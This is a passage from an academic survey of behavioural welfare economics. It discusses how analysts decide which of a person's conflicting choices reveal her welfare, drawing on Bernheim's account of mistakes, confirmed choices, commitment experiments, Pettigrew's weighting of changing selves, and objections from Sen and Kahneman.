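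If the patient underestimates the pain, she is misinformed, and the analyst has a reason to discount her decision on Monday. If she predicts the pain correctly and still wants to go without the drug, she has made a judgment about her own life that she will reject on Thursday. Her being calm on Monday doesn't establish that it was the better judgment. To tell which is true, the analyst could ask her to predict the pain and compare her prediction with what she reports later, as Sayette and colleagues did with the urge to smoke.

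### Judgments about means and judgments about ends

Bernheim would exclude choices only when the person misunderstood what she was choosing. He distinguishes *direct judgments*, which are about outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from *indirect judgments*, which are about the means to those outcomes. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but misremembers the yellow one as holding bananas. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, so she takes the yellow box. Her direct judgment of the fruits is fine, but her indirect judgment of the boxes is poor, because she would take the red one if she looked again.

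If Norma ultimately wants a state of mind, such as feeling satisfied, then even choosing an apple over a pear is an indirect judgment, because the fruit is only a means to that state. Bernheim thinks she can still judge well if she has eaten enough of both to know how each makes her feel.

He holds that economic research has so far found fault only with indirect judgments. When an analyst objects to a direct judgment, the two of them merely disagree about what makes a life good. Bernheim therefore replaces the three standard premises of welfare economics with two:

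- Each of us is the best arbiter of our own well-being in matters of direct judgment and of correctly informed indirect judgment.
- When we choose, we try to select whatever we judge to be best for us.

Neither premise requires stable preferences, so two correctly informed choices can conflict without either being a mistake.

The word "mistake" needs care here. Economists often define a mistaken choice as one that goes against the person's true preferences. But they infer her true preferences from the choices that are not mistaken, so they need to know one before they can find the other. Bernheim avoids this circle by defining a mistake without mentioning preferences. It has two parts:

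1. The person's understanding of her options and their outcomes is inconsistent with the information available to her. Bernheim calls this *characterisation failure*.
2. There is another option on the menu that she would choose over this one in a setting where she didn't misunderstand.

The second part matters because people can choose well for bad reasons. If Norma liked pears more than apples, taking the yellow box would not be a mistake, no matter how bad her memory was.

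Bernheim and Rangel's favourite example is the American visitor to London who looks left and steps into the road, although he knows that traffic comes from the right. Everyone would pull him back. The analyst can justify this without assuming anything about what he wants, because he looked only one way, says he thought it was safe, and waits for traffic to pass when he looks both ways.

What people say afterwards can also help, but only if it concerns facts. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may have changed her mind. But if she says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified her error.

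An analyst can often apply the definition without knowing much psychology. Suppose Norma will pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. When asked, she says she has passed 70% of her science tests in the last three years, but she has actually passed 90%. After being reminded of the correct figure, she will pay $80. If the analyst finds no other errors through further questions, he counts her second choice instead of her first. He doesn't need to work out her real chance of passing, or whether she would enjoy the money more after passing or failing.

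Kőszegi and Rabin go further and use mistakes to uncover preferences. In one of their examples, a person bets on tails after a coin has come up heads three times, and on heads after three tails, even when the other bet pays more overall. She evidently believes that the other side is "due". Suppose that after three heads she turns down a gamble that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. Since she expects tails, she must like four oranges more than five apples. Bernheim accepts this reasoning but notes that it works only where the analyst knows the true odds and the person doesn't care about the event itself. He would instead keep renaming the sides of the coin, so that she can't tell which side is supposed to be due, and count the choices she makes then.

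Bernheim thinks some well-known work fails his demanding standard. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the price on the shelf includes sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till. They took the choices made with the full price on display as the correct ones. But when they surveyed shoppers leaving the store, most knew about the taxes. The price tags may have changed what shoppers thought about when deciding whether to buy, and in that case neither choice need be mistaken. Bernheim would accept their conclusion if they could show that shoppers forget the tax at the shelf.

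Norah has presumably eaten plenty of apples and chocolate bars, so both of her choices probably count. Unless the analyst can find a fact that she got wrong on one of the two occasions, he must again leave the snacks unranked.

### Testing financial education

Bernheim, Ambuehl and Lusardi used the definition to find out whether teaching people about compound interest makes them better off. Evaluations of such courses usually test what people have learned or check whether they save more. Neither measure shows that people choose better by their own standards, because a course can also influence them through social pressure or deference to the teacher.

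The researchers had people value the same investment under two descriptions. For example, asset A is $10 invested for 15 days at 6% a day, compounded daily, and asset B pays $24 in 15 days. The two are equivalent, because 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 23.97. Someone who mistakenly uses simple interest will think A pays only $19.

Suppose Norman will pay up to $18 for B but only $14 for A. The gap alone doesn't show that he is making a mistake, since the two descriptions might draw his attention to different things. But if he also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has grounds to exclude his choices about A and keep those about B. If someone offers him A for $15, he turns down an asset worth $18 to him and loses $3. The most he can lose this way is $4, the gap between his two valuations. If every price in a range is equally likely, his expected loss is proportional to the square of the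 gap.

Bernheim reports that the main course substantially improved people's understanding of compound interest, and they said they used what they had learned. On average it also raised their valuations, countering the common tendency to underestimate compounding. Yet it didn't increase their welfare overall. People learned from the substance of the course, but their behaviour changed because of its motivational rhetoric, which affected them indiscriminately. Presumably some people who had undervalued the asset came closer to its worth, while others who had been about right ended up overvaluing it.

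The investments were artificial, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about retirement saving. Bernheim defends the experiment by arguing that a course that doesn't help people apply compound interest to a simple problem is unlikely to help them with a harder one, except by accident. The experiment does show why an analyst should not count a choice as well informed merely because the person had been taught about the subject beforehand.

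### Paying to bind oneself

People's willingness to pay to restrict their own future choices doesn't settle which choice should count. Norah might give up a dollar to make her apple order binding, but she would be deciding in advance again, so her decision would only repeat the view she held when she placed the order. On the day, she might pay a dollar to be released from it. Bernheim makes a similar point about a drinker who says she wishes she could stop. If she means it, she would commit to soda beforehand, but that commitment would be one more choice that conflicts with her choice of wine.

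People also accept commitments for reasons that have little to do with self-control. In an experiment with 1,248 participants, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019, *Who Chooses Commitment?*) studied contracts that penalised people for missing a gym attendance target and offered no financial gain for meeting it. Many took up contracts to go more often, and attendance rose significantly. But about half of those people also took up contracts to go *less* often. It is hard to see how someone who wants help getting to the gym could also want a penalty for going.

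Carrera and colleagues measured time inconsistency separately and found little association between it and taking up a contract. Information that made people more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. This makes sense if people had been too optimistic, because someone who realises she will skip the gym even with a contract also expects to pay the penalty. The researchers attribute take-up partly to mistaken beliefs and noise in how people valued the contracts. Using a model of present bias, they estimate that offering the contracts lowered consumer surplus, leaving people worse off on balance. A plain subsidy for each visit would have achieved the same average change in attendance more efficiently.

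*When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment on saving, also found that commitments can do harm. Low-income people could open an account that committed them to regular instalments, and they chose both the savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. The accounts greatly increased average bank savings, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. They may have chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan but large enough to hurt.

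Refusing a commitment is no more conclusive than accepting one. Kőszegi and Rabin observe that a person may decline because she naively expects to resist temptation, or because she finds it unpleasant to admit that she can't. In the second case, she might be better off if someone else removed the sweets, even though she would never choose to have them removed. This ambiguity also complicates the test that Krügel and Uhl propose for the snack and smoking experiments, which is to diagnose a forecasting error only if participants turn down the chance to make their first choice binding. After the gym experiment, it is doubtful that researchers could infer much about what any one participant had foreseen from whether they accepted or refused.

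### Several selves or one resolute person

Krügel and Uhl object to picking any one of a person's selves as the true one. They would instead treat a reversal as a conflict between alternating preferences, at least until someone proves otherwise. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. As a boy, Schelling saw a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen himself against the cold by taking a blanket off his bed. He removed the blanket while he was warm, leaving a later, colder self to sleep without it.

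On this view, outsiders should be slow to intervene in a person's inner conflict, because the person may be managing it quite rationally, whereas a bias is a reason to correct them. That is sensible advice for a government that could leave people alone. Like Mill's argument, however, it doesn't help a planner who has to choose for someone, for example when ordering their lunch.

In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches (2020) argues that some people do have a standpoint that deserves priority. His example is Joe, who is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Hausman supposes that Joe cares more about his health and appearance than about the pleasure of cake, and that he regrets his sugar binges, so he truly prefers the fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity.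 He gives more weight to pleasure in front of the cake and to his waistline in front of the mirror. Anyone who favours his preference at the mirror has to show that he reasons badly in the cafeteria.

DesRoches tries to show this for a Joe who has a *value commitment* to his health. Joe feels positively about his health, still approves of that attitude when he reflects on it, and treats it as a reason for action in many situations. This makes the commitment more stable than a whim or passing preference. DesRoches claims only that satisfying the preferences that come from such a commitment is evidence that Joe is better off.

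Suppose Joe faces 100 choices between cake and fruit. Each time, he wants cake now and fruit on all the other occasions. If he always chooses what he wants in the moment, he ends up with 100 slices of cake. But even when the cake is in front of him, he would rather have 100 pieces of fruit than 100 slices of cake, so following his immediate preferences leaves him worse off by his own standards.

Joe could protect himself by drinking a litre of water before he goes in, which would dull his craving but make him uncomfortable. DesRoches calls this *sophisticated* choice, because Joe foresees the temptation and takes precautions. *Resolute* choice means making a plan and sticking to it without precautions. If Joe is resolute, he gets the fruit without the discomfort, so both his earlier and his later self are better off than if he had drunk the water.

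A resolute Joe may still eat cake sometimes. His plan may allow for it, since one slice in 100 choices hardly makes a diet unhealthy. He may also reconsider and give up his commitment. Finally, a craving may be strong enough to cross what the philosopher David Gauthier calls a *threshold of immediacy*. Joe should ask whether, at that moment, he would be willing to give in to every craving as strong as this one. If he would, he may eat the cake, and an economist who steered him to the fruit would make him worse off by his own standards.

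The argument works best against someone who makes an exception for himself every day. It is less convincing about a single lunch, because Joe would like one slice of cake and 99 pieces of fruit even better than 100 pieces of fruit. It applies to that lunch only if Joe believes that giving in today will lead him to give in on other days, or that he has no better excuse today than he will have then. The comparison with drinking water also assumes that Joe can stick to his plan unaided, which a person with a self-control problem may be unable to do. DesRoches sets aside the debate about when resolute choice is feasible.

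He also leaves it to economists to find out who has such a commitment. They can't tell from Joe's choice of cake, which could be a lapse, a treat he had planned, or the result of a craving above his threshold. Joe would have been better off with the fruit only if the cake was a lapse.

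## Asking the person, and what to do when values change for good

Joe may be able to tell an economist whether choosing cake was a lapse. Ferreira bases a criterion on such judgments. The analyst asks people which of their past choices they would want to repeat, and uses only those choices as guidance.

### Confirmed choices

Suppose a person once chose x from a certain menu in a certain frame, and an analyst evaluates her welfare at a later date, T. In Ferreira's definition, she *confirms* the choice if, at T, she would want herself to select x when facing the same menu in the same frame. The analyst asks her, and her answer is a *stated meta-choice*, which is different from a prediction of what she would do. In a study by Benjamin and colleagues, 929 people considered hypothetical choices, such as whether to take a job that left more time for sleep or one that paid more. They said which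 option they thought they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed in 28% of 7,302 pairs.

After ordering the apple and then taking the Snickers, Norah might say that she would want herself to take the Snickers in both situations. Her order for the apple then no longer counts, and the Snickers ranks higher. She could just as well have confirmed the apple. Under this criterion, Norah decides which choice counts, whether or not it was the earlier or calmer one.

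She may also disown everything she has done. Ferreira illustrates this with a smoker, using Dalton and Ghosal's model of addiction. An earlier version of the model, in their *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare* (2011), is about a man deciding whether to drink. Alcohol is worth 1 to him, and being drunk is worth −2. If he treats his state as fixed, drinking always looks better by 1, so he drinks and ends up at −1. If he had taken into account that drinking would make him drunk, he would have abstained and ended up at 0. His choices are consistent, so an analyst using P* would rank drinking above not drinking.

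The smoker similarly assumes that her health won't change, but it gets worse. Eventually she says she would like to quit. She doesn't confirm her choices to smoke, and she has no past choice of not smoking to confirm, so Ferreira leaves the two options unranked. Her answer is enough to discard her past choices but not to rank quitting above smoking, because he treats choices as the main evidence and uses people's answers only to decide which choices count. He concludes that a planner should offer people like her free consultations with specialised doctors rather than ban smoking. In 2019, Britain's Office for National Statistics reported that 52.7% of smokers wanted to quit.

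A change of mind is easier to handle. Suppose Norah used to order pork chops, but since 2021 she has ordered the vegetarian roast because she has come to oppose animal suffering. P* does not rank the two dishes. If the analyst asks her now, she disowns her pork orders and confirms her roast orders, so the roast ranks higher.

Discarding choices can bring back the circles that P* avoids. For instance, this happens if the person choosing among an apple, a pear and a plum confirms her choices from the three pairs but not her choice from the full bowl. Ferreira accepts this limitation and notes that most other ways of discarding choices share it.

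### The case for letting people decide

Ferreira compares confirmed choices with two rivals, which are choices that nothing contradicts and choices made after rational deliberation. His argument has four premises:

1. If one proxy for welfare does better than another at tracking preference satisfaction, at tracking well-being and at respecting a person's sovereignty over her own life, it is the more reliable proxy.
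2. Confirmed choices do better on preference satisfaction.
3. They do better on well-being.
4. They do better on sovereignty.

He limits the argument to the date of the evaluation and to welfare as the person herself judges it. He claims that confirmed choices do better on all three counts, so he doesn't have to say how much each count matters, as he would if they did worse on even one.

In support of the second premise, he imagines that Norah buys standard travel insurance after careful thought, then feels unexpectedly responsible for the decision and wishes she had bought the premium policy. Because she deliberated and no other choice contradicts this one, both rival criteria rank the standard policy higher even though she now disagrees. Conversely, a criterion that requires deliberation would exclude habits that people never think about but often have good reasons for.

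The insurance example relies on trusting Norah's second thoughts over her first, so Bernheim's complaint about identifying mistakes by regret also applies. Ferreira answers that the analyst wants to know what is good for her at T, so her attitudes at T are the relevant ones. He finds a similar idea in Gul and Pesendorfer, who would test whether a policy benefits a person by asking if she would vote for it in the period when it is introduced. This is reasonable when the effects are immediate, but an insurance policy covers a whole trip, and Norah may change her mind again before it ends.

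The well-being premise rests on what people's answers reveal about their values, regrets and self-control. A student who is content to watch television instead of studying can confirm his choice, while a smoker who relapses despite wanting to quit won't confirm hers. An analyst who treated every failure of self-control as a mistake would overrule both choices. Ferreira also cites a survey in which American adults traded off aspects of well-being from a list of more than 100. Being a good person who lives by one's values ranked fourth among the personal aspects. This is evidence that people care about living by their values, but not that their answers about past choices reflect how well they do so. Ferreira concedes that confirmed choices don't show how intensely people enjoy things.

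His argument from sovereignty is that respecting a person means respecting the choices she wants others to respect. For example, someone who alternates between pork and the roast for variety can confirm both choices, and the analyst rightly leaves them unranked. This seems the strongest of the three arguments, because the rival criteria let an economist discard choices that the person stands by. But which choices she confirms may depend on when she is asked. As a boy, Schelling would presumably have confirmed taking the blanket off his bed if someone had asked him while he was warm, and disowned it in the middle of the night.

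### Framed, strategic and hungry answers

Economists have traditionally distrusted what people say about themselves because people face no penalty for answering falsely, and Ferreira agrees that they face none. He expects people to be fairly honest about their shopping and less so about crime or tax avoidance. People may also answer strategically when their answers could influence policy. A smoker who wants to quit might deny it if she thinks admitting it will lead to higher cigarette taxes. Even an honest answer can depend on the wording of the question, and in unfamiliar decisions, such as some medical ones, people may not know enough.

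Ferreira therefore also defines a *well-considered* confirmed choice, one the person would want herself to make from the same menu under favourable conditions. The analyst might give her information, have her swear to tell the truth, ask the question in several ways, or point out answers that contradict each other. But this returns some power to the analyst, since someone has to decide which conditions are favourable. Ferreira replies that the person still makes the judgment herself, whereas economists who look for rational deliberation often infer it from indirect evidence, such as studies of other people. That is a real difference, but advice can change people's answers without informing them, as when the course on compound interest changed behaviour through its rhetoric.

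Suppose the analyst questions Norah at 4 pm, when she is hungry. Her answer is a good guide if a planner is about to hand her a snack, because her hunger affects what the snack will do for her. If the planner is ordering for next month, her answer is open to projection bias, like the orders of the hungry office workers in Amsterdam.

Ferreira discusses a parallel case in which Norah loved the theatre matinee she saw last Wednesday. This Wednesday her friend Maria asks if she would want to go again that day, and Norah says no because she is hungover. Maria is right not to invite her that day, but she would be wrong to conclude anything about next Wednesday from Norah's answer. Ferreira suggests that Maria could ask specifically about next Wednesday. This makes the question clearer but doesn't remove the bias, since the office workers also knew when they would get their snack.

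The analyst could also ask Norah twice, once hungry and once full. But if she confirms the Snickers at 4 pm and the apple at 1 pm, her confirmations conflict just as her choices did, and the analyst again needs a reason to favour one of them. Ferreira cites no experiment that compares the criteria directly, and he calls for such experiments.

Fallible answers can still be useful when acting on a wrong one does little harm. Ferreira suggests directing *nudges*, which change how options are presented without removing any, only at people who don't confirm what they do. A health service could keep a register of smokers who want to quit and nudge only them. He also supports the American rule that lets people cancel a door-to-door purchase within three days, because it adds an option. His argument doesn't support a compulsory waiting period before a divorce, which takes an option away.

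### Wanting to want something else

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a *second-order desire*. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Ferreira describes stated meta-choices as an observable measure of such desires. Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to whole rankings. A person may rank pork above the roast but prefer to be someone who ranks the roast above pork. Economists usually assume that a person has one stable higher-order ranking. Ferreira instead asks about particular choices and allows the answers to change over time.

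If one attitude can overrule another, a further attitude might overrule that one too. Suppose the smoker suspects that she wants to quit only because her colleagues disapprove, and she wishes she cared less about their opinion. If her second-order desire can overrule her craving, it is unclear why this third-order desire can't overrule the second-order one. To stop at any level, we need a reason why desires at that level have an authority the others lack. Gary Watson pressed this objection against Frankfurt, arguing that second-order desires are just more desires. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no question about higher-order desires remains. This answer helps a planner only if he can tell when she has made such a commitment.

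The regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks higher-order desires reveal a person's true self. It matters less for Ferreira, who claims only to have found a useful but fallible indicator. An analyst could check how much it matters in practice by asking people whether they stand by their answers and counting how many change them.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives an example of a higher-order desire (a desire about one's own desires) that has nothing to do with weakness of will. Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. But he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and if he spends more time with her he probably will. Pettigrew rejects the idea that Giang's higher-order desire should settle the matter, because it would then have a veto over everything else he values. Giang has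 to compare a life that suits the values he has now with one that suits the values he would acquire.

### When the change is permanent

Hunger passes, so an analyst can wait and ask again. But when someone's values change for good, the answer depends on when the analyst asks. In 2020 Norah would have confirmed a choice of pork, and now she confirms the roast. Her present view should clearly decide tonight's dinner, but it is harder to say which view to follow when the decision itself changes what the person values.

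In one of Pettigrew's cases, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would find the book disappointing and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. So she won't confirm her choice afterwards, whichever she makes.

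Deborah's case has the opposite structure. She has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She now strongly prefers to wait. But if she doesn't, she will probably love her child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for any other, and she would endorse her choice. Almost everyone would still say she should wait. More than Deborah's own welfare is at stake, but the case shows how a decision can change a person's preferences so that she later endorses it. Outside influences such as a job, a culture or software can also change preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss the case of software in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

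Derek Parfit asked whether desires a person has given up still count. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, he recalls that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He did lose the desire, which raises the question of whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. That seems right about Norah's pork, since she now thinks she was wrong to want it. But if Parfit's old desire stops counting merely because he no longer has it, it is hard to see why desires he has yet to acquire should count, since he doesn't have those now either.

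Brandt discusses an apparent counterexample to the view that past values count for nothing, which he attributes to Parfit and James Griffin. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always wanted to face death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, a healthy atheist who converts in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Few people would object to her calling a priest. If Pettigrew is right, Bill's case is another conflict between hot and cold choices, and doesn't show whether abandoned values count.

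### Following tastes wherever they lead

In 1971 the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker modelled a consumer whose current tastes depend on what she consumed last. One bundle of goods counts as better than another in the long run if she would move from the second to the first in steps that are each an improvement by her tastes at the time. Dalton and Ghosal relate this to their own model, in which the drinker also takes his present state as given whenever he chooses.

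Jon Elster, a social theorist, objected that a series of such improvements can ruin a person. Suppose someone always craves whichever drink she has had less of lately. She has 8 cups of tea and 12 of coffee a week, so she gladly switches to 9 of tea and 6 of coffee. Now she is short of coffee and accepts 4 of tea and 7 of coffee. This leaves her short of tea, so she accepts 5 of tea and 3 of coffee. Every step gave her more of what she craved, yet she now has less of both drinks than at the start. An analyst could avoid this error by comparing the first amounts with the last.

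If tastes adapt to what a person already has, she may instead refuse a step that would benefit her. Elster compared such *adaptive preferences* to those of Aesop's fox, who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about people who live in lasting poverty or subjection and come to want very little. A woman who never had the chance to go to school may say she doesn't want an education, and may confirm every choice that kept her at home. Ferreira concedes that the analyst may need objective information here, such as how people have adapted to their conditions.

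But the analyst can't discard every preference that began as an adjustment. A runner who takes up chess after an injury may come to love the game. A better test seems to be whether the person would still turn down the lost option if she could have it. By that test, the colostomy patients who say they are happy but would pay large sums to reverse the operation still prefer to be healthy. The test works less well for schooling, because school changes what people value. Whether the woman stays at home or goes to school, she might later confirm that choice.

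### Experiences nobody can judge beforehand

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that decisions such as having a child pose a further difficulty. Becoming a parent teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way, and it also changes what she cares about. So she can't tell beforehand how good the new life would be for her, and afterwards she judges it by different values.

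Pettigrew treats this ignorance as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance she would value parenthood at 9 if she became a parent, and a 40% chance she would value it at 3. Her expected utility as a parent is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. She might base these probabilities on how parenthood has affected people like her.

Paul objects that someone who settled such a personal matter by statistics about other people would not be choosing authentically. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that people should act on what they know, and that probabilities drawn from such statistics don't amount to knowledge. Pettigrew agrees that sparse statistics are a poor basis for a decision. But he thinks that using them more carefully can justify a probability, and that people sometimes have to act on justified probabilities that fall short of knowledge. This answers the objection that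 a person can't predict her future values, but she still has to decide how much they should count against her current ones.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes to treat a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. The present self makes the decision on behalf of the group. For each possible state of the world, she multiplies every self's utility by a weight and adds up the results. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. She then averages over the states using the probabilities she assigns to them now, so the value of an option is

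sum over all states s of P(s) × [w₁ × U₁(s) + w₂ × U₂(s) + …]

where U₁ is the first self's utility from that option and w₁ is that self's weight. He doesn't average the selves' probabilities, because a rational person's present beliefs already take into account what her earlier selves learned and what her later ones are likely to find out. With values, however, a self whose wishes she ignored would have grounds for complaint.

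Suppose the outcomes are certain. Option X is worth 2 to the past self, 8 to the present self and 5 to the future self, and option Y is worth 7, 5 and 7.

| Weights (past, present, future) | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 5 | X |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5 | 6.3 | Y |
| 0, ½, ½ | 6.5 | 6 | X |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.8 | X |

The person chooses X if she considers only her present preferences, but Y if she gives equal weight to her past, present and future preferences. If she ignores her past preferences and weighs the other two equally, she chooses X again, so the choice can depend on Parfit's question about whether abandoned desires still count.

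All this assumes that the selves' utilities are on a common scale. Tripling the present self's numbers wouldn't change any choice she would make alone, but with equal weights X would then beat Y by 10.3 to 9.7. Some philosophers deny that it makes sense to compare utilities between selves, even within one life. Pettigrew's method depends on solving this problem, and he devotes a chapter to it.

### What could justify the weights

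Pettigrew argues that rationality places almost no constraints on the weights. He offers considerations that a person may find reasonable to take into account, mostly drawn from Parfit's idea that people should care more about the selves to whom they are more closely connected. Two selves are closely connected if they share many memories, beliefs and values.

Pettigrew applies this to Aneri, who is choosing between a job as a conservation officer and training for the police. She values self-direction fairly highly, and conservation work would suit her. In the police she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. If she considered only how well each job would fit the values she would have in it, she would join the police and give up her present values for this tiny gain. She can avoid this by giving more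 weight to selves who share her present values. Pettigrew also rejects a requirement to weigh all selves equally, because it would force some people to make decisions they felt alienated from.

The values of a person's past selves can deserve weight because of the sacrifices those selves made. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and often stayed at home to practise and study instead of seeing her friends. Two weeks ago her values changed, and she now wants to study particle physics. She has a university place only because of those years of work. Pettigrew thinks she therefore owes her earlier selves some consideration, just as a granddaughter might owe some to a grandmother who gave up her own interests to educate her.

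He adds a condition to prevent a kind of moral blackmail, in which people do favours to create obligations. An effort doesn't count as a sacrifice if achieving its purpose would have repaid the person who made it. Oddly, this means that if Blandine studied to keep her options open, her earlier selves have a claim on her, but if she studied to become a musician, they have none. The condition thus excludes people like the young poet, who worked for what their later selves abandoned.

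Where a claim does exist, it can change the decision. In the example, suppose the present self always gets twice the weight of the future self. X then wins if the past self's weight is below about 0.21, and Y wins if it is above that. But the argument from sacrifice doesn't give a number for this weight, so we can't use it to decide between X and Y.

### Objections to the weighted average

Weights that favour the present can produce the reversals that the analyst hoped to resolve. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 on the past, present and future selves, X wins today. When the future self becomes the present one, her weight rises to 0.6. If today's self then gets 0.3 and the earliest self 0.1, Y wins by 6.4 to 5.6. Arif Ahmed argues that discounting by connectedness, as Parfit recommends, is irrational because someone could exploit such reversals with a series of offers that left the person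 worse off at some times and better off at none. Pettigrew grants that she would typically be exploitable but denies that this makes her irrational. If her values really have changed, it would be strange to require her choices to stay the same.

Another objection, which Pettigrew takes from Matthias Hild, is that the verdict can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. He imagines adopting a girl who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. If the description omits her temperament, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If it includes her temperament, he calculates that adopting scores 0. But he assigns a third of the probability to cases in which he has become certain of her temperament and is wrong, which the rest of the example rules out. With probabilities that fit the example, adopting scores 2 either way. The example doesn't demonstrate the problem, though he also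 gives a general argument for it. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change any self's utilities.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the method offers little practical guidance. Pettigrew's character Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but he knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri points out that the promise comes out best under some weights and not under others, and that rationality doesn't determine which weights to use, so Fernando can afterwards defend almost any decision as the best one.

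Connectedness favours the promise, because Fernando is closer to his present self than to the retired one. Burri responds with the case of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, though one could reasonably hold that her later values are morally better and deserve more weight. Pettigrew's theory allows for that consideration and any number of others, but it doesn't determine how to combine them. Burri recommends the book anyway, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. A planner choosing for Fernanda would have to set her weights for her. He could ask her for them, but her answer would depend on the values she holds that day.

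## Objections to choice as a guide to welfare

All the criteria so far start from a person's choices and differ only in which ones they count. Some critics reject this starting point, arguing that people often choose for reasons other than their own good, that their choices are a poor guide to how their lives will feel, and that they may have no settled preferences for their choices to reveal. These objections could mean that analysts should stop relying on choices, or only that they should be more selective.

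### Duty, promises and other people

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. A woman who helps an injured stranger because his pain upsets her acts from sympathy, and she feels better when his pain stops. She acts from commitment if she helps because she thinks she ought to, even though she expects to end up worse off than if she had walked past. An analyst who infers her welfare from her choice will conclude in both cases that helping was better for her, which is wrong in the case of commitment.

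The argument against relying on her choice has three premises:

1. Choosing x over y is evidence that x is better for a person only if she had her own good in mind.
2. People often have something else in mind, such as a duty, a promise or another person's good.
3. Their choices alone don't reveal which it was.

Excluding mistaken choices doesn't solve this problem. Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that someone can choose to suffer a harm in another person's place without being irrational. If she also knows what she is doing, her choice stays in the welfare-relevant domain no matter how strictly the analyst screens for errors.

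The problem is easy to miss because "prefer" has two meanings. In Hausman's example, Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband she would stay sober. We can say that she preferred wine but kept her promise, or that she preferred water because of her promise. Hausman calls the preference for wine her *overall* preference, which reflects most of what matters to her but competes with her duties. Her choice reveals only her *total* preference, the one for water, which reflects everything that matters to her.

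Fanciullo traces the difference to two kinds of desire. A *genuine* desire is for something that attracts a person, while a *behavioural* desire is only a disposition to get something. Someone who loathes going to the dentist may still have a behavioural desire to go. He argues that choice is closely connected with preferences that include behavioural desires, and welfare with preferences based only on genuine ones. A planner could still send this person to the dentist for her own good, because she is presumably also averse to toothache.

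A formula in Bernheim's 2008 paper shows how little choices may reveal about a dutiful person, even if they are perfectly consistent. Suppose her well-being from taking option x is

f(x) − α × [g(most virtuous option available) − g(x)]

where f(x) is what she gets out of the option, g(x) is how virtuous it is, and α is how much guilt bothers her. Say α is 10, visiting a sick aunt has an f of 1 and a g of 3, and going hiking has an f of 5 and a g of 1. If she hikes when she could have visited, she ends up at 5 − 10 × 2 = −15. If she visits, she ends up at 1, so she visits. When the aunt is away and hiking is the most virtuous thing left to do, she ends up at 5. She is therefore better off without the option of visiting, but her choices don't reveal this. She would make the same choices if the hike were worth 0 to her, or 20.

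Hausman responds by treating preferences as evidence of welfare only when people are self-interested, well informed and rational. This rules out Jill's glass of water but allows many ordinary purchases. Norah's snack affects hardly anyone else, so both of her conflicting choices probably concern her own good. An analyst who is unsure about a person's motives can ask about them.

Another reply changes what the analyst measures. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes that "welfare" in economics can be a general measure of how a policy affects a person by her own standards, rather than of what is truly good for her. The reason to use this measure may be respect for her autonomy. On that view, a planner should respect Jill's promise whether or not water is better for her.

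The two uses of "welfare" can lead to different results when the planner adds up effects across people. Suppose a woman gives $100 to flood victims out of duty. If the planner follows her choice, he records her as no worse off and the victims as $100 better off. If he is measuring well-being, he should record her as worse off. Sen's objection is a reason for him to separate the choices people make for themselves from those they make for others, but not a reason to ignore the choices they make for themselves.

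### Experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that economists had lost sight of how outcomes feel. People's choices reveal their *decision utility*. Their *experienced utility* is the sum of how good or bad they feel from moment to moment. If someone feels 3 points above neutral for the first two hours of an evening and 2 points below for the last hour, the evening's experienced utility is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4.

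One objection to relying on choice is that a person's welfare consists in how her life feels, and her choices are a poor guide to this. She may mispredict her feelings, or she may not be trying to have the best ones. The studies of projection bias and the study of kidney patients support the claim that people mispredict their feelings.

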